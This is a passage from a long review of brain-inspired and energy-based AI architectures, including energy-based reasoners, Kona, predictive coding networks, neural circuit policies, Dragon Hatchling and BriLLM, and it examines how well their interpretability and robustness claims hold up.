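On mazes, the first version could assign a longer path a lower energy than a shorter one, although the task was to find the shortest. The total energy was the sum of contributions from individual cells, and the model had learned negative contributions for path cells. Chen and colleagues corrected this by preventing negative contributions, after which path cells contributed more than open ones and detours increased the total energy.

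This is a modest gain in interpretability. The total was a sum over cells, so the team could see which cells were responsible and repair the design. However, each cell's contribution also depends on the rest of the maze, because attention mixes information from all the cells before the model calculates that contribution. Chen and colleagues tested only structured puzzles and left open whether the method would work for larger models or for language.

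### Kona and the claim that errors can be located

Logical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, has made the strongest claims about transparency. In January 2026, it announced Kona 1.0, an energy-based reasoning model. It also named Yann LeCun, a long-standing advocate of energy-based models, as chair of its technical research board. The company's technical post, *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), says Kona can score a partial solution and predict which constraint it breaks and which step introduced the contradiction. The product page, *Kona 1.0*, says the system "replaces trust with proof" and makes audits possible.

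Sudoku, which Logical Intelligence chose for its public demonstration, illustrates what these claims require. A programmer could define the energy as the total number of pairs of equal digits, counted separately in each row, column and box. Two 5s in the same row and the same box would then add two to the energy. The program can list both violations, and anyone can check them. A full grid that keeps the original clues and has zero energy is a correct solution.

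Even this readable energy cannot always locate a mistake in a partial solution. Suppose the first row of a small Sudoku with the digits 1 to 4 reads 1, 2, 3 and a blank, and the last column already has a 4 lower down. No digit appears twice, so the energy is zero, but nothing fits in the blank. Any of the digits filled in earlier could be the error. A learned energy would be useful if it gave this grid a high value, because it would detect a problem that the rule counter misses. But nobody can confirm that by reading a formula, since the network's weights determine the energy.

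A single total energy also can't show where a fault is. Locating the fault requires either separate contributions to the energy, as in the mazes, or a gradient showing which changes would lower it. Either way, experimenters have to test the suggested location, for example by putting one wrong digit into a solved grid and checking whether the model identifies it. For partial grids, a conventional Sudoku solver could show whether any solution remains and which digits would have to change.

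Logical Intelligence's technical post, launch announcement and product page report no such experiment and give no accuracy figures for Kona. They also describe Kona as reasoning with continuous vectors instead of words, which could make it harder to audit. An auditor can at least read a language model's written reasoning, though it may not be faithful, but would need a translation of Kona's vectors that someone had shown to be accurate.

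No outside group appears to have published a test of Kona's claims. In September 2026, the company's chief strategy officer again argued on a podcast that Kona is reliable, according to TWiT.tv's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Energy-based reasoners have used a learned energy to solve Sudoku very well, but they are a different system from Kona.

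Logical Intelligence's strongest evidence concerns another product, Aleph, which coordinates language models, Kona and other tools. The company reports that Aleph achieved a near-perfect score on PutnamBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems that require formal proofs. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so the result can be trusted whether the proof came from an energy-based model, a language model or a person. The score does not show that Kona's energy is meaningful, and the company does not say how much Kona contributed. An auditor could rely on the checked proof without understanding Kona, but would still have to check that the formal statement expressed what the customer wanted to guarantee.

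## Predictive coding networks (1999–2026)

Predictive coding networks learn by lowering an energy, much as energy-based reasoners do to find an answer. This energy is a sum of prediction errors, one for each neuron, so a person could inspect each neuron's contribution separately.

### From a theory of the cortex to a training method

In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it. The lower area passes up only the error, meaning the difference between its activity and the prediction, and the higher area uses this error to improve its next prediction. As van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek explain in *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (2024), this means the brain doesn't have to transmit what it already expects. Rao and Ballard's simulated network reproduced several known responses of neurons in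 the visual cortex.

In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz used the theory to train classifiers. They reversed the direction of prediction, so that each layer predicts the next one on the way from the image to the label. If a is the activity of a layer and μ is the previous layer's prediction of it, the error is ε = a − μ, and the energy is

E = ½ Σ ε²,

summed over all neurons. Training on one example takes three steps:

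1. Fix the input at the image and the output at the correct label.
2. Adjust the activities in between, a little at a time, until the energy stops falling.
3. Change each weight in proportion to the activity of the neuron it comes from, multiplied by the error of the neuron it leads to.

Suppose a chain has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with both weights equal to 1. The input is 1 and the target is 3. The hidden activity h starts at its predicted value of 1, so the only error is 2, at the output, and the energy is ½(0² + 2²) = 2. Raising h reduces the output error but creates an error at the hidden neuron. The energy is lowest at h = 2, where both errors are 1 and the energy is ½(1² + 1²) = 1. The first weight then changes in proportion to 1 × 1 = 1, and the second in proportion to 2 × 1 = 2.

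Backpropagation leaves h at 1 and sends the output error of 2 back through the second weight, so both weights change in proportion to 2. The two methods change the weights in the same direction but by different amounts. Once a predictive coding network has settled, each weight can be updated using only information from the neurons at its two ends, which is why many neuroscientists find the method more plausible than backpropagation.

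*PreCNet* (2020) calls predictive coding a general scheme with no single "correct" model. Some researchers use the local learning rule above. Others copy only the arrangement of predictions and errors and train the network by backpropagation, so their successes are not evidence for the learning rule.

Predictive coding might improve neural networks in three main ways. Explicit errors might show a person where the network's predictions failed, feedback might clean up a corrupted image, and letting activity settle before changing the weights might protect old knowledge. The hope for readable errors comes mostly from the design. *Predictive Coding* (2022), a survey that promotes the method as an alternative to backpropagation, instead emphasises flexibility, because the same network can classify images, generate them and recall memories.

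### Whether anyone can read the errors

When a trained classifier is given a new input, its internal errors are all zero. Its output is not fixed to the correct answer at that stage, so the activities can settle until every prediction is exactly right, which gives the same result as an ordinary forward pass. In the example, the untrained chain outputs 1 when the correct answer is 3, yet both of its internal errors are zero. The errors therefore can't be used to explain the answer or to detect that it is wrong.

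During training the errors are not zero, but they don't identify which feature of the image was unexpected. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) note in *Error Highways* that once the network has settled, each hidden error equals the next layer's errors carried back through the weights, which is how backpropagation calculates its error signals. A hidden error thus shows how changing that neuron would affect the output error, and an engineer can calculate the same kind of number for any ordinary network.

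Networks that predict towards the image, as Rao and Ballard proposed, do keep some error when they process a new picture, but *Bidirectional predictive coding* (Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz, 2025) found that they classified poorly. Networks that predict from the image to the label classified well, but the images they generated from a label contained hardly any features of the class. Oliviers and colleagues combined both directions of prediction in small networks with two hidden layers. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, the combined networks classified about as well as those that predict the label and generated images about as well as those that predict the image. These images show what a network expects a typical shirt to look like, but they don't explain why it classified a particular picture as a shirt.

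The most thorough inspection of error signals was of PredNet, which William Lotter, Gabriel Kreiman and David Cox introduced in 2016. PredNet predicts the next frame of a video and learns by backpropagation. *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020) explains that PredNet's lowest layer predicts the pixels, and each higher layer predicts the errors of the layer below instead of that layer's activity. According to *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the field, it was unclear how much PredNet's departures from the standard scheme affect its behaviour.

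Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, tested PredNet on 220,000 short videos of people handling objects and plotted the average error in each layer. According to the theory, errors should shrink towards the top, because each layer explains part of what reaches it. In every video they plotted, the errors grew towards the top. PredNet also made better predictions when training reduced only the lowest layer's error than when it reduced the errors in all layers, as Lotter's group had found on other videos. Rane and colleagues concluded that the lowest layer produced the next frame and the other layers supported it by working together as one ordinary deep network. The errors were useful to read because they showed that the layers were not doing what the design suggested.

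PredNet's predictions were also simpler than they looked. If nothing had moved in the previous two frames, the network copied the last one. It continued smooth movements, but when several outcomes were possible, such as a thumb moving up, down or not at all, it blurred that area of the frame. When Rane and colleagues fed its own predictions back in as input, it returned to copying after two steps.

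Lotter's group had hoped that a network would have to learn about objects to predict video well. Rane and colleagues added a classifier to PredNet's top layer and trained the whole system to also name the action, choosing from 174 labels such as "pretending to put something on a table". It scored 28.2%, compared with 11.5% for the data set's original baseline and 51.4% for the best system at the time. Penalising it more heavily for wrong verbs made almost no difference, which suggests that the top layer held little more information about the action. *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* similarly found that PredNet predicted best of the models it compared but separated categories least clearly, so a network can predict well without forming categories that a person would recognise.

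### Robustness through feedback

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added feedback to two standard image classifiers, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, that others had already trained on ImageNet. They left the original weights unchanged and trained new connections to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above, using only clean images. The network first processes an image in the usual way and then updates each layer repeatedly. With the preset values, a layer's new activity is

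0.8 × (input from below) + 0.1 × (prediction from above) + 0.1 × (old activity) − 0.01 × (error gradient).

The last term adjusts the layer so that it better predicts the one below. Before the first update, the network is identical to the original classifier, so any change in accuracy comes from the added feedback.

When Choksi and colleagues added random noise to the images, accuracy improved with each update, with only a small loss on clean images. Activity in every layer also moved closer to what the clean image would have produced. This supports the idea that feedback removes noise, since nobody had trained the connections to do so.

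Results were more mixed on ImageNet-C, a broader test with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. With the preset values, feedback helped with several kinds of random noise but did not improve the overall score, which rose only after the team tuned the values for the task. ResNets were harder to improve. The team made them more robust by tuning the values separately for each kind of noise, which isn't an option when the corruption is unknown, but struggled to find one setting that worked for all of them.

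Feedback also made adversarial attacks somewhat less successful on average, though it made a few more successful. One attack used only the network's outputs, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for the improvement. However, the team ran this attack on just 100 images and one of the two networks. They acknowledged that their networks were still far from the best defences and suggested adding adversarial training.

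Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, reported much larger gains. They used a predictive coding network as a filter in front of an ordinary classifier. As the network settles, it changes the altered image to be closer to its own prediction. After filtering, a convolutional network correctly classified 84% of the altered MNIST digits it had previously misclassified.

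However, the attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the filter would look for changes that survive it, as later attackers did with capsule networks and spiking networks. The filter was also a poor classifier on its own, with an accuracy of 74% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10. The main results came from images that the filter had classified correctly before the attack, which excludes more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images.

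Salvatori, Song and colleagues (2022), in *A Stable, Fast, and Fully Automatic Learning Algorithm for Predictive Coding Networks*, tested another kind of reliability: calibration, or how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Their method, incremental predictive coding, changes the weights at every settling step rather than only at the end. When they trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, its average calibration error was 0.05 with their method and 0.12 with backpropagation. The team also rotated or blurred the images, added noise, or changed their colour, brightness or contrast. Even at the third of five levels of corruption, their network was better calibrated than the backpropagation network was on normal images.

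A network whose confidence matches its accuracy is useful but not necessarily robust. In the team's ordinary accuracy tests, AlexNet scored 72.4% when trained with incremental predictive coding and 75.6% with backpropagation.

### Learning without forgetting

A network that learns a new task often overwrites what it learned for an earlier one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Predictive coding might reduce this because the activities settle before any weight changes, so the changes fit together better. If the two weights in the earlier example change by half the calculated amounts, predictive coding makes them 1.5 and 2 and the output reaches the target of 3, while backpropagation makes both weights 2 and the output overshoots to 4. This difference depends on the step size, because backpropagation would also reach 3 if the weights changed by about 37% of the calculated amounts. Van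 Zwol and colleagues cite studies in which settling first improved learning from a series of tasks, and others in which it explained patterns in human and animal learning that backpropagation could not.

Two more recent sources give only limited support. *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2025) compared networks that generate examples of old tasks and rehearse them while learning new ones. The predictive coding version retained old tasks 15.3% better on average than the version trained by backpropagation. Because both versions rehearsed, the result does not show that predictive coding would prevent forgetting on its own. *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) uses a one-layer network on a small set of digits as its example. That network used sparse coding, a related method in which only a few neurons are active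 at once. Because it has only one layer, it can't test a theory about layers predicting one another.

Innocenti says in the doctoral thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) that researchers have not consistently observed predictive coding's suggested advantages over backpropagation, such as faster training.

### Deeper networks

Most early experiments used small networks, and different groups chose different tasks. In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024) searched extensively for good settings, then compared six versions of predictive coding with backpropagation on the same network designs. The table gives the accuracy of the best version of each method. The VGG designs are plain convolutional networks with 5, 7 or 9 layers, and ResNet-18 has 18.

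| Network | CIFAR-10, predictive coding | CIFAR-10, backpropagation | CIFAR-100, predictive coding | CIFAR-100, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 89.5% | 89.4% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| VGG-7 | 88.4% | 89.9% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| VGG-9 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 60.7% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 70.4% | 93.2% | 29.5% | 72.3% |

Predictive coding matched or slightly outperformed backpropagation in five-layer networks. Its performance fell as more layers were added, while backpropagation did best with the deepest network. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 scored 16.0% with predictive coding and 58.0% with backpropagation.

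The error signal fades as it moves back through the layers. Settling usually starts from a forward pass, which makes every error zero except the one at the output. The signal then moves back one layer per step, and each step multiplies it by the step size λ, so a layer k steps from the output first receives a signal proportional to λᵏ. If λ is 0.1, a layer ten steps away first receives about one ten-billionth of the original signal. Pinchetti and colleagues found that in a three-layer network, the first hidden layer's share of the energy could be a million times smaller than the last layer's. Larger steps removed this imbalance but made the network much less accurate.

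Settling also slows training. With predictive coding, one pass through the training data took 5.3 seconds for VGG-5 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.6 seconds for backpropagation, and 54.6 seconds for VGG-7 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 7.6. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (Zahid, Guo and Fountas, 2023) calculated that none of the variants it studied could run faster than backpropagation. However, Salvatori and colleagues proved that the time for one weight update in incremental predictive coding does not grow with depth if the network trains on the whole data set at once and all layers work in parallel. Running the layers in parallel requires suitable hardware, and networks normally train on small batches.

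Salvatori and colleagues trained small language models, transformers with two blocks, on 200,000 text samples. Incremental predictive coding did better than backpropagation at filling in missing words (a perplexity of 106 against 120) but worse at predicting the next word (143 against 113), which is how today's large language models work.

Innocenti's thesis describes the first stable training of predictive coding networks with more than 100 layers, on simple classification tasks. The method rescales the weights by the network's width and depth, and uses skip connections that carry activity past each layer. Mohammadi and Ororbia objected that these connections let the network reach good accuracy while its middle layers hardly learn. They were promoting their own method, but they also showed that in a 64-layer network, the error needed thousands of settling steps to reach the early layers.

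In June 2026, Mohammadi and Ororbia trained networks of up to 128 layers without skip connections. Their method sends the output error straight to the hidden layers through fixed random weights, at every settling step. The table shows accuracy on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes.

| Layers | Data set | Standard predictive coding | With direct error connections | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
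| 4 | MNIST | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| 128 | MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| 4 | Fashion-MNIST | 88.1% | 86.3% | 88.6% |
| 128 | Fashion-MNIST | 12.4% | 82.1% | 85.6% |

The improvement came from the direct connections. When the team gradually weakened them in a 64-layer network, accuracy fell back to about chance. But the deepest networks were less accurate than those with four layers, so these tasks can't show any benefit from depth. The direct connections also make the errors harder to interpret, because each hidden error now includes a random mixture of the output errors as well as the signal from the next layer.

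### If both methods learn the same thing

Researchers have long known that predictive coding and backpropagation can make similar weight changes. Rosenbaum (2021) reviewed the mathematics in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) proved in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* that the difference disappears in networks much wider than they are deep.

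To see why, suppose the chain in the earlier example has 100 hidden neurons instead of one, each contributing a hundredth of the output. The output is still 1 and the target 3, but the adjustment is now spread across all the hidden neurons, so each activity rises only from 1 to about 1.02. Multiplied by 100 for comparison, the weight changes are about 1.98 before each hidden neuron and 2.02 after it, close to backpropagation's 2 and 2. With a single hidden neuron, predictive coding gave changes of 1 and 2.

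The proof covers linear networks, which have no activation functions. It assumes that the activities have settled completely and that weights and learning rates are scaled to keep training stable as networks grow. Under those conditions, the relative difference between the two methods' weight changes shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. Innocenti and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, including a convolutional network on ImageNet and a small transformer on Shakespeare's text. In networks much wider than deep, the two methods' weight changes pointed in almost the same direction. The tests ran for only 100 training steps, partly because the deepest networks needed up to 100,000 settling steps to converge.

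This result helps explain how a brain could learn as effectively as backpropagation does, but it weakens the case that predictive coding would produce more transparent networks. If two networks start with the same weights and make nearly the same changes, they end up with nearly the same weights, which are equally hard to interpret. The result is relevant to modern language models, which Innocenti and colleagues note are typically at least ten times wider than deep. A language model trained by predictive coding would probably need the same interpretability tools as any other.

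Any protection against forgetting that comes from different weight changes should also shrink. Innocenti and colleagues consider a potential advantage over backpropagation to have been shown in only one regime, where certain networks that are deeper than they are wide learn faster. Training in that regime becomes unstable as the networks grow.

Small differences between the two methods could still add up over a full training run, and Innocenti and colleagues leave open whether another stable way of scaling the weights would preserve a difference. The proof also covers only networks that predict a target from an input, so a network that instead predicts the image could learn something different.

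### Active inference and explainable agents

Active inference extends predictive coding from perception to action. An agent keeps a model of how hidden causes produce what it observes, and chooses actions that it expects to lead to preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty. In 2023, Mahault Albarracin and colleagues, several of them at the company VERSES, argued in *Designing Explainable Artificial Intelligence with Active Inference* that such agents could track and report the reasons for their own decisions. They proposed a design that would let people inspect and audit the agent's model of the world.

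This is plausible when the model is small and a person has named its parts. A robot looking for a key might assign an 80% probability to the drawer and 20% to the shelf, and open the drawer first. Those numbers determine the choice, so reporting them would explain it faithfully. An engineer could test the explanation by swapping the probabilities and checking whether the robot goes to the shelf first.

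This example is readable because its states have names, as in a concept bottleneck model. States that a deep network learned from video would have no such names. Albarracin and colleagues proposed an architecture but did not test whether its explanations were faithful. No outside group appears to have published such a test for their design or for VERSES's agents.

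## Brain-inspired controllers and language models (2020–2026)

An agent is easiest to audit when it has few parts and someone can name each one. One group of researchers tried this by modelling a very small steering network on a worm's nervous system. Pathway, a Palo Alto startup, has since made a similar claim about a language model with tens of thousands of neurons, saying that single connections in it represent concepts.

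### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and their collaborators first reused the reflex circuit that makes the worm pull back when touched, applying it to simulated control tasks and to parking a small robot. In their best-known work, *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), they used only the general pattern of the worm's wiring to keep a car in its lane.

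A convolutional network first turns the camera image into 32 numbers. A "neural circuit policy" of 19 neurons and 253 synapses then turns those numbers into a steering command. Its neurons respond faster or more slowly depending on their input. For a neuron with one incoming synapse, the activity x changes at the rate

dx/dt = −(1/τ + w s) x + (x_rest/τ + w s E).

Here s is the sending neuron's signal, between 0 and 1, and w is the strength of the synapse. Without input, x drifts back to its resting level x_rest over a time τ. The synapse pulls x towards the level E. Collecting the terms that multiply x gives an effective response time of τ/(1 + τ w s). If τ is one second and w is 4, the neuron takes about a second to respond when s is 0 and a fifth of a second when s is 1. Hasani's group called this a liquid time constant.

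Synced (2020) reported that the small controller's errors were comparable to those of larger networks, although the whole system was 63 times smaller than the best convolutional network. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network with a gated memory, made the smallest errors on recorded drives but steered badly when the team randomly disturbed its input. This test covered noise but not deliberate attacks. According to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the controller also steered a real car.

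Hasani made a stronger claim of transparency in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), saying that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". To support this, the team plotted the activity and response time of every neuron during a drive, and compared how the controller's cells and 64 LSTM cells varied with the steering angle. They also found that the system attended mainly to the kerb and the horizon.

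The controller has 19 neurons, so a person can look at all of these plots, which is an advantage. But a neuron that is active in left turns may be causing the turn or only following it, and a plot can't show which. The controller's 32 inputs also have no labels. They come from an ordinary convolutional network that does all of the image processing, so the readable part of the system begins only after the image has been interpreted.

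### A comparison with other small controllers

Any network of 19 neurons is easier to inspect than one with thousands, whatever its wiring. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared neural circuit policies with other controllers that had a similar number of cells. The team included Hasani and Daniela Rus, who had both worked on the 2020 controller. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, making a simulated animal run, and keeping a car in its lane in a simulator.

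For each neuron, the team trained a decision tree to predict its activity from quantities that people can name, such as the pendulum's angle and speed. Each path through the tree is a rule, for example "the angle is positive and the speed is negative". A neuron that needs only a few short rules is easier to describe. The team also calculated how much better each rule matched its best-matching neuron than the second-best. A large gap means one neuron specialises in that behaviour.

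| Measure | Running, worm-inspired | Running, best other | Driving, worm-inspired | Driving, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and second-best neuron (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Rules per neuron (lower is better) | 3.9 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Conditions per rule (lower is better) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The worm-inspired network was clearly ahead on the running task. On the driving task, its neurons were more specialised, but a GRU, another standard recurrent network, needed slightly fewer and shorter rules. Some of the rules were informative. In the running task, for example, one neuron followed the phases of the stride and another was most active when the animal was about to trip.

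This is moderate support for the 2020 claim. The comparison may have favoured the worm-inspired network, because Wang and colleagues examined only one of its layers, the command neurons, but the whole recurrent state of most of the other networks. The rules are also post-hoc explanations, built from quantities the researchers had chosen. The team relied on an earlier study linking shorter rules to faster human responses and did not ask anyone to use these rules. Nor did they change a neuron to see whether the robot behaved accordingly.

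### What Liquid AI kept

Hasani, Lechner, Rus and Alexander Amini, all from the 2020 team, founded the company Liquid AI in 2023. Its LFM2 language models, released in 2025, do not use the original neuron. They combine short convolutions with a few standard attention layers. The company found this arrangement by searching for designs that run fast on phones and laptops. The input still controls how strongly signals pass through the convolutions, but many ordinary networks have gates that do this.

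Liquid AI promotes these models mainly for their speed and low memory use. The evidence for readable neurons came from controllers with at most a few dozen neurons, and it does not apply to a language model with hundreds of millions of weights and a different design.

### Dragon Hatchling: memory in the synapses

Pathway's model was designed as a language model from the start. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, called BDH, in which each neuron is a particle on a graph. The particles all follow the same simple rules and exchange signals along the graph's connections. A particle's activity is never negative, and only about 5% of the particles are active at a time.

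Some connections are fixed after training and hold what the model has learned. Others, which the team calls synapses, change as the model reads and serve as its working memory. Two rules govern them. If neuron i has activity X(i) and its synapse to neuron j has strength σ(i, j), it adds

X(i) σ(i, j)

to the evidence for j. And if i is active with strength Y(i) just before j is active with strength X(j), the synapse grows by

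Y(i) X(j).

The model strengthens a synapse when the two neurons it connects fire in sequence. This is Hebb's idea, which Hopfield used to store patterns. Suppose a synapse has strength 0.5. A neuron with activity 0.8 then adds 0.4 to the evidence for its neighbour. If the two later fire in sequence with activities 0.6 and 0.5, the synapse grows by their product, 0.3, to 0.8. The same activity of 0.8 now adds 0.64. Older changes fade as the model processes more text. Kosowski and colleagues compare a strong synapse to an informal rule, "i suggests j", which makes the model more likely to consider j next without meaning that j is true.

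The model uses Hebb's rule to remember a text, but it learned language through ordinary backpropagation. When the team stopped backpropagation from running through earlier words, the model could still produce language but could no longer match concepts between languages.

### The GPU version and linear attention

Sending signals along individual connections is slow on graphics processors, so the team ran its experiments on a version called BDH-GPU. In this version, each neuron contributes to a shared message of 256 numbers, then receives the same total as every other neuron and responds according to its own weights. A model with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons with 768 weights each, and uses the same weights in every layer.

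The working memory becomes a form of linear attention, which uses the similarities between words as they are instead of putting them through a softmax. If earlier word τ produced the neuron activities x_τ and a value v_τ, and the current word produces x_t, then, leaving out the fading, the result is

Σ v_τ (x_τ·x_t) = (Σ v_τ x_τᵀ) x_t.

Computing the left side requires going back over every earlier word, but the right side requires only the sum in brackets, a table that the model updates after each word. Suppose two earlier words had activities (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 5 and 7. The table is then (5, 7), and for a new word with activities (1, 0) the model retrieves 5.

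A full table of synapses for 32,768 neurons would have more than a billion entries per layer. BDH-GPU instead stores a compressed table with 256 numbers per neuron, so researchers have to reconstruct a synapse to inspect it. The reconstruction is exact only if one ignores the normalization steps, and these models generally fail to train without those steps.

Any network with linear attention keeps a table like this, and someone could call its entries synapses too. As with the match between Hopfield networks and attention, the formula alone does not give the entries a meaning. BDH's vectors are unusually wide and mostly zeros, which might make single entries easier to interpret, but only experiments can show whether it does.

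### How well it performs

Kosowski and colleagues report that BDH matches transformers built like GPT-2, a model from 2019, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their most detailed comparison used only 380 megabytes of training text, taken from translations of European Parliament debates, which is very little for the largest models. The version that matched the transformer at every size had extra gates and combined predictions from all its layers, neither of which is part of the basic brain-inspired design. The team tuned one setting of the transformer at each size, so the baseline was reasonable, though old. Albergotti (2025), in *New AI research claims to be getting closer to modeling human brain*, noted that nobody had yet proven the method at scale.

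In 2026 a developer tried to repeat the comparison. SlayerLab's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines* trained BDH and four other designs, including a transformer and the recurrent model Mamba-2, at three sizes. On one of the two processors used, BDH's loss (prediction error) was 2.60 at 25 million parameters, 2.61 at 50 million and 2.74 at 100 million. The best of the other designs stayed at about 3.24.

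The networks had barely begun to learn when BDH showed this apparently large lead. The Pathway team estimates that a model that predicts each letter only from the one before it has a loss of about 2.4 on similar text, which is better than any result in the comparison. Larger versions of BDH also did worse, although the largest models trained on shorter passages. The replication suggests that BDH learns faster at first, as the team had also reported, but it can't confirm that BDH keeps up with transformers once both are fully trained.

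### Two named synapses

The evidence for interpretability is much thinner. The team examined a model with 49,152 neurons that had learned to translate between English and French, Spanish or Portuguese. They searched for synapses whose strength distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences, and named two. The "currency synapse" grew stronger after words such as "dollar", and the "country synapse" after the names of countries. Both responded in more than one language; the currency synapse, for example, reacted to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling".

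They tested one of the two synapses statistically. ChatGPT wrote 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies. In a random pair with one sentence from each group, the currency sentence produces the higher synapse value about 95% of the time. A network of this size has about 2.4 billion pairs of neurons per layer, so a search is bound to find some that fit a small sample by accident. Testing on new sentences was a sensible precaution against this, and chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

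The test shows that one synapse is a good detector of sentences about currency. Calling it monosemantic would also require evidence that it ignores related subjects. Sentences about budgets, prices or bank loans would have been a harder test of this than sentences about politics in general. The search also stopped at two good examples, so it does not show how many of the other synapses have an identifiable meaning.

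Kosowski and colleagues did not run the same test on a transformer, although their table comparing the designs lists transformers as having some neurons that respond to a single important concept. A fair comparison would require searching a transformer of the same size, trained on the same text, for its best currency detector. Also testing an ordinary network with linear attention would show whether BDH's wide, sparse vectors make a difference.

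The synapse tests were not causal either, though a causal test would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could strengthen the synapse from neuron i to neuron j by adding to the memory stored for j a multiple of the 256 weights through which i broadcasts. The English word "mark" can mean a sign or the old German currency, and French has different words for the two. If the label is right, strengthening the currency synapse should make the model more likely to choose the French word for the currency. If strengthening it had no effect, the synapse might still track currencies without the model relying on it.

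The experiment on sparse activity used a different model and an artificial task, in which a random eight-letter word appeared eight times in a row. In the second layer, between 4.0% and 7.5% of neurons were active while the model was memorising the word, and about 2.5% during the repetitions. The network evidently activates fewer neurons when it can predict what comes next, which may save energy but does not show what the active neurons represent.

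The team also reconstructed the fixed connections of a smaller model. They kept the 46,820 strongest links among 8,192 neurons. These links formed clusters that nobody had designed, but the team did not identify what any cluster does. In another experiment, they joined a model trained on French to one trained on Portuguese by placing their neurons side by side. The combined model translated both languages into English almost as well as the separate models, but mixed up French, Spanish and Portuguese when translating from English. This is some evidence that groups of neurons can work independently, and it is the closest the team came to changing parts of the network and observing the result.

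Pathway's public claims have grown without new evidence. *What emerges in trained BDH models*, published in August 2026, presents the same currency synapse and calls the statistical result "proof of interpretability". It adds that users may be able to watch synapses during a decision and intervene when the model starts to go wrong. That would require a large set of labelled synapses that pass the causal test.

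CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026), by the developer behind the SlayerLab comparison, is more careful. It describes the original tests as compelling probes, not a complete benchmark of interpretability. The developer trained a small BDH model that writes plausible Polish sentences, but did not test any synapses as part of the training.

### Later results on puzzles

Pathway has since concentrated on reasoning. It announced that BDH solved 97.4% of a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles, while leading language models scored close to zero. Personal notes by zby, in *Ingest*, list those models as o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7, all from early 2025. Small networks built for such puzzles are a better comparison, and the energy-based reasoner described earlier reached 99.4%. Outsiders can't easily check Pathway's figure, because Pathway says an internal version produced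 it and the public code does not reproduce it.

In August 2026 the company reported a score of 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for BDH-CQ, a specialised model with 150 million parameters, at an estimated cost of $0.0007 per task. According to CodeSOTA, an independent evaluation reproduced the score by testing the model as a black box. This is the best outside confirmation of any BDH result, but it covers only accuracy, because black-box testing doesn't examine how a model works internally.

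HKU SPACE's *Pathway's brain-inspired architecture development on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* describes BDH-CQ's reasoning as latent. Like Kona's, it does not take place in words, so it may be hard to audit. The same post says that BDH's synapses give visibility into the model's reasoning. An auditor would need to know what the synapses mean while the model works on a puzzle, but the published examples of what synapses mean come from translating parliamentary debates.

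### BriLLM

In 2025, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University made the even broader claim that the design of its language model, BriLLM, made every node interpretable. The team called BriLLM the first brain-inspired large language model and said that ordinary networks are interpretable only at their inputs and outputs. In BriLLM, every token has its own node in a graph, and a signal of 32 numbers travels from node to node. Each ordered pair of tokens has its own matrix, which transforms the signal. The model predicts the token whose node receives the strongest signal.

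Each node in BriLLM has a readable name because the designers assigned it a token. An ordinary language model also has one output unit per token, and those labels don't explain its choices. An explanation of BriLLM's choices would have to come from the signal and the matrices, which have no labels. With a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens, a separate matrix for every pair would require about 16 billion weights, though the team reduced this number by letting rare pairs share matrices.

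The first version predicted text about as well as GPT-1, a model from 2018. That result measures performance, while the claim of full interpretability rested on how the nodes were defined. One test of the claim would be to silence the node for one word in the prompt and check whether the model continues as if that word were missing. A positive result would show only that the word mattered, and an auditor would still have to work out from the matrices why that word led to the token the model chose.

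## Why some claims persisted after negative results

The claims about BDH and BriLLM are so recent that few outsiders have tested them. Researchers have tested capsule networks since 2018, mostly with disappointing results, yet new papers still describe them as interpretable and robust. Careless citation explains part of this, but defenders also have two serious arguments. They say that the tests used a poor version of a good idea, and that the idea could not be tested fairly on computers built for other networks.

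### What later papers repeat

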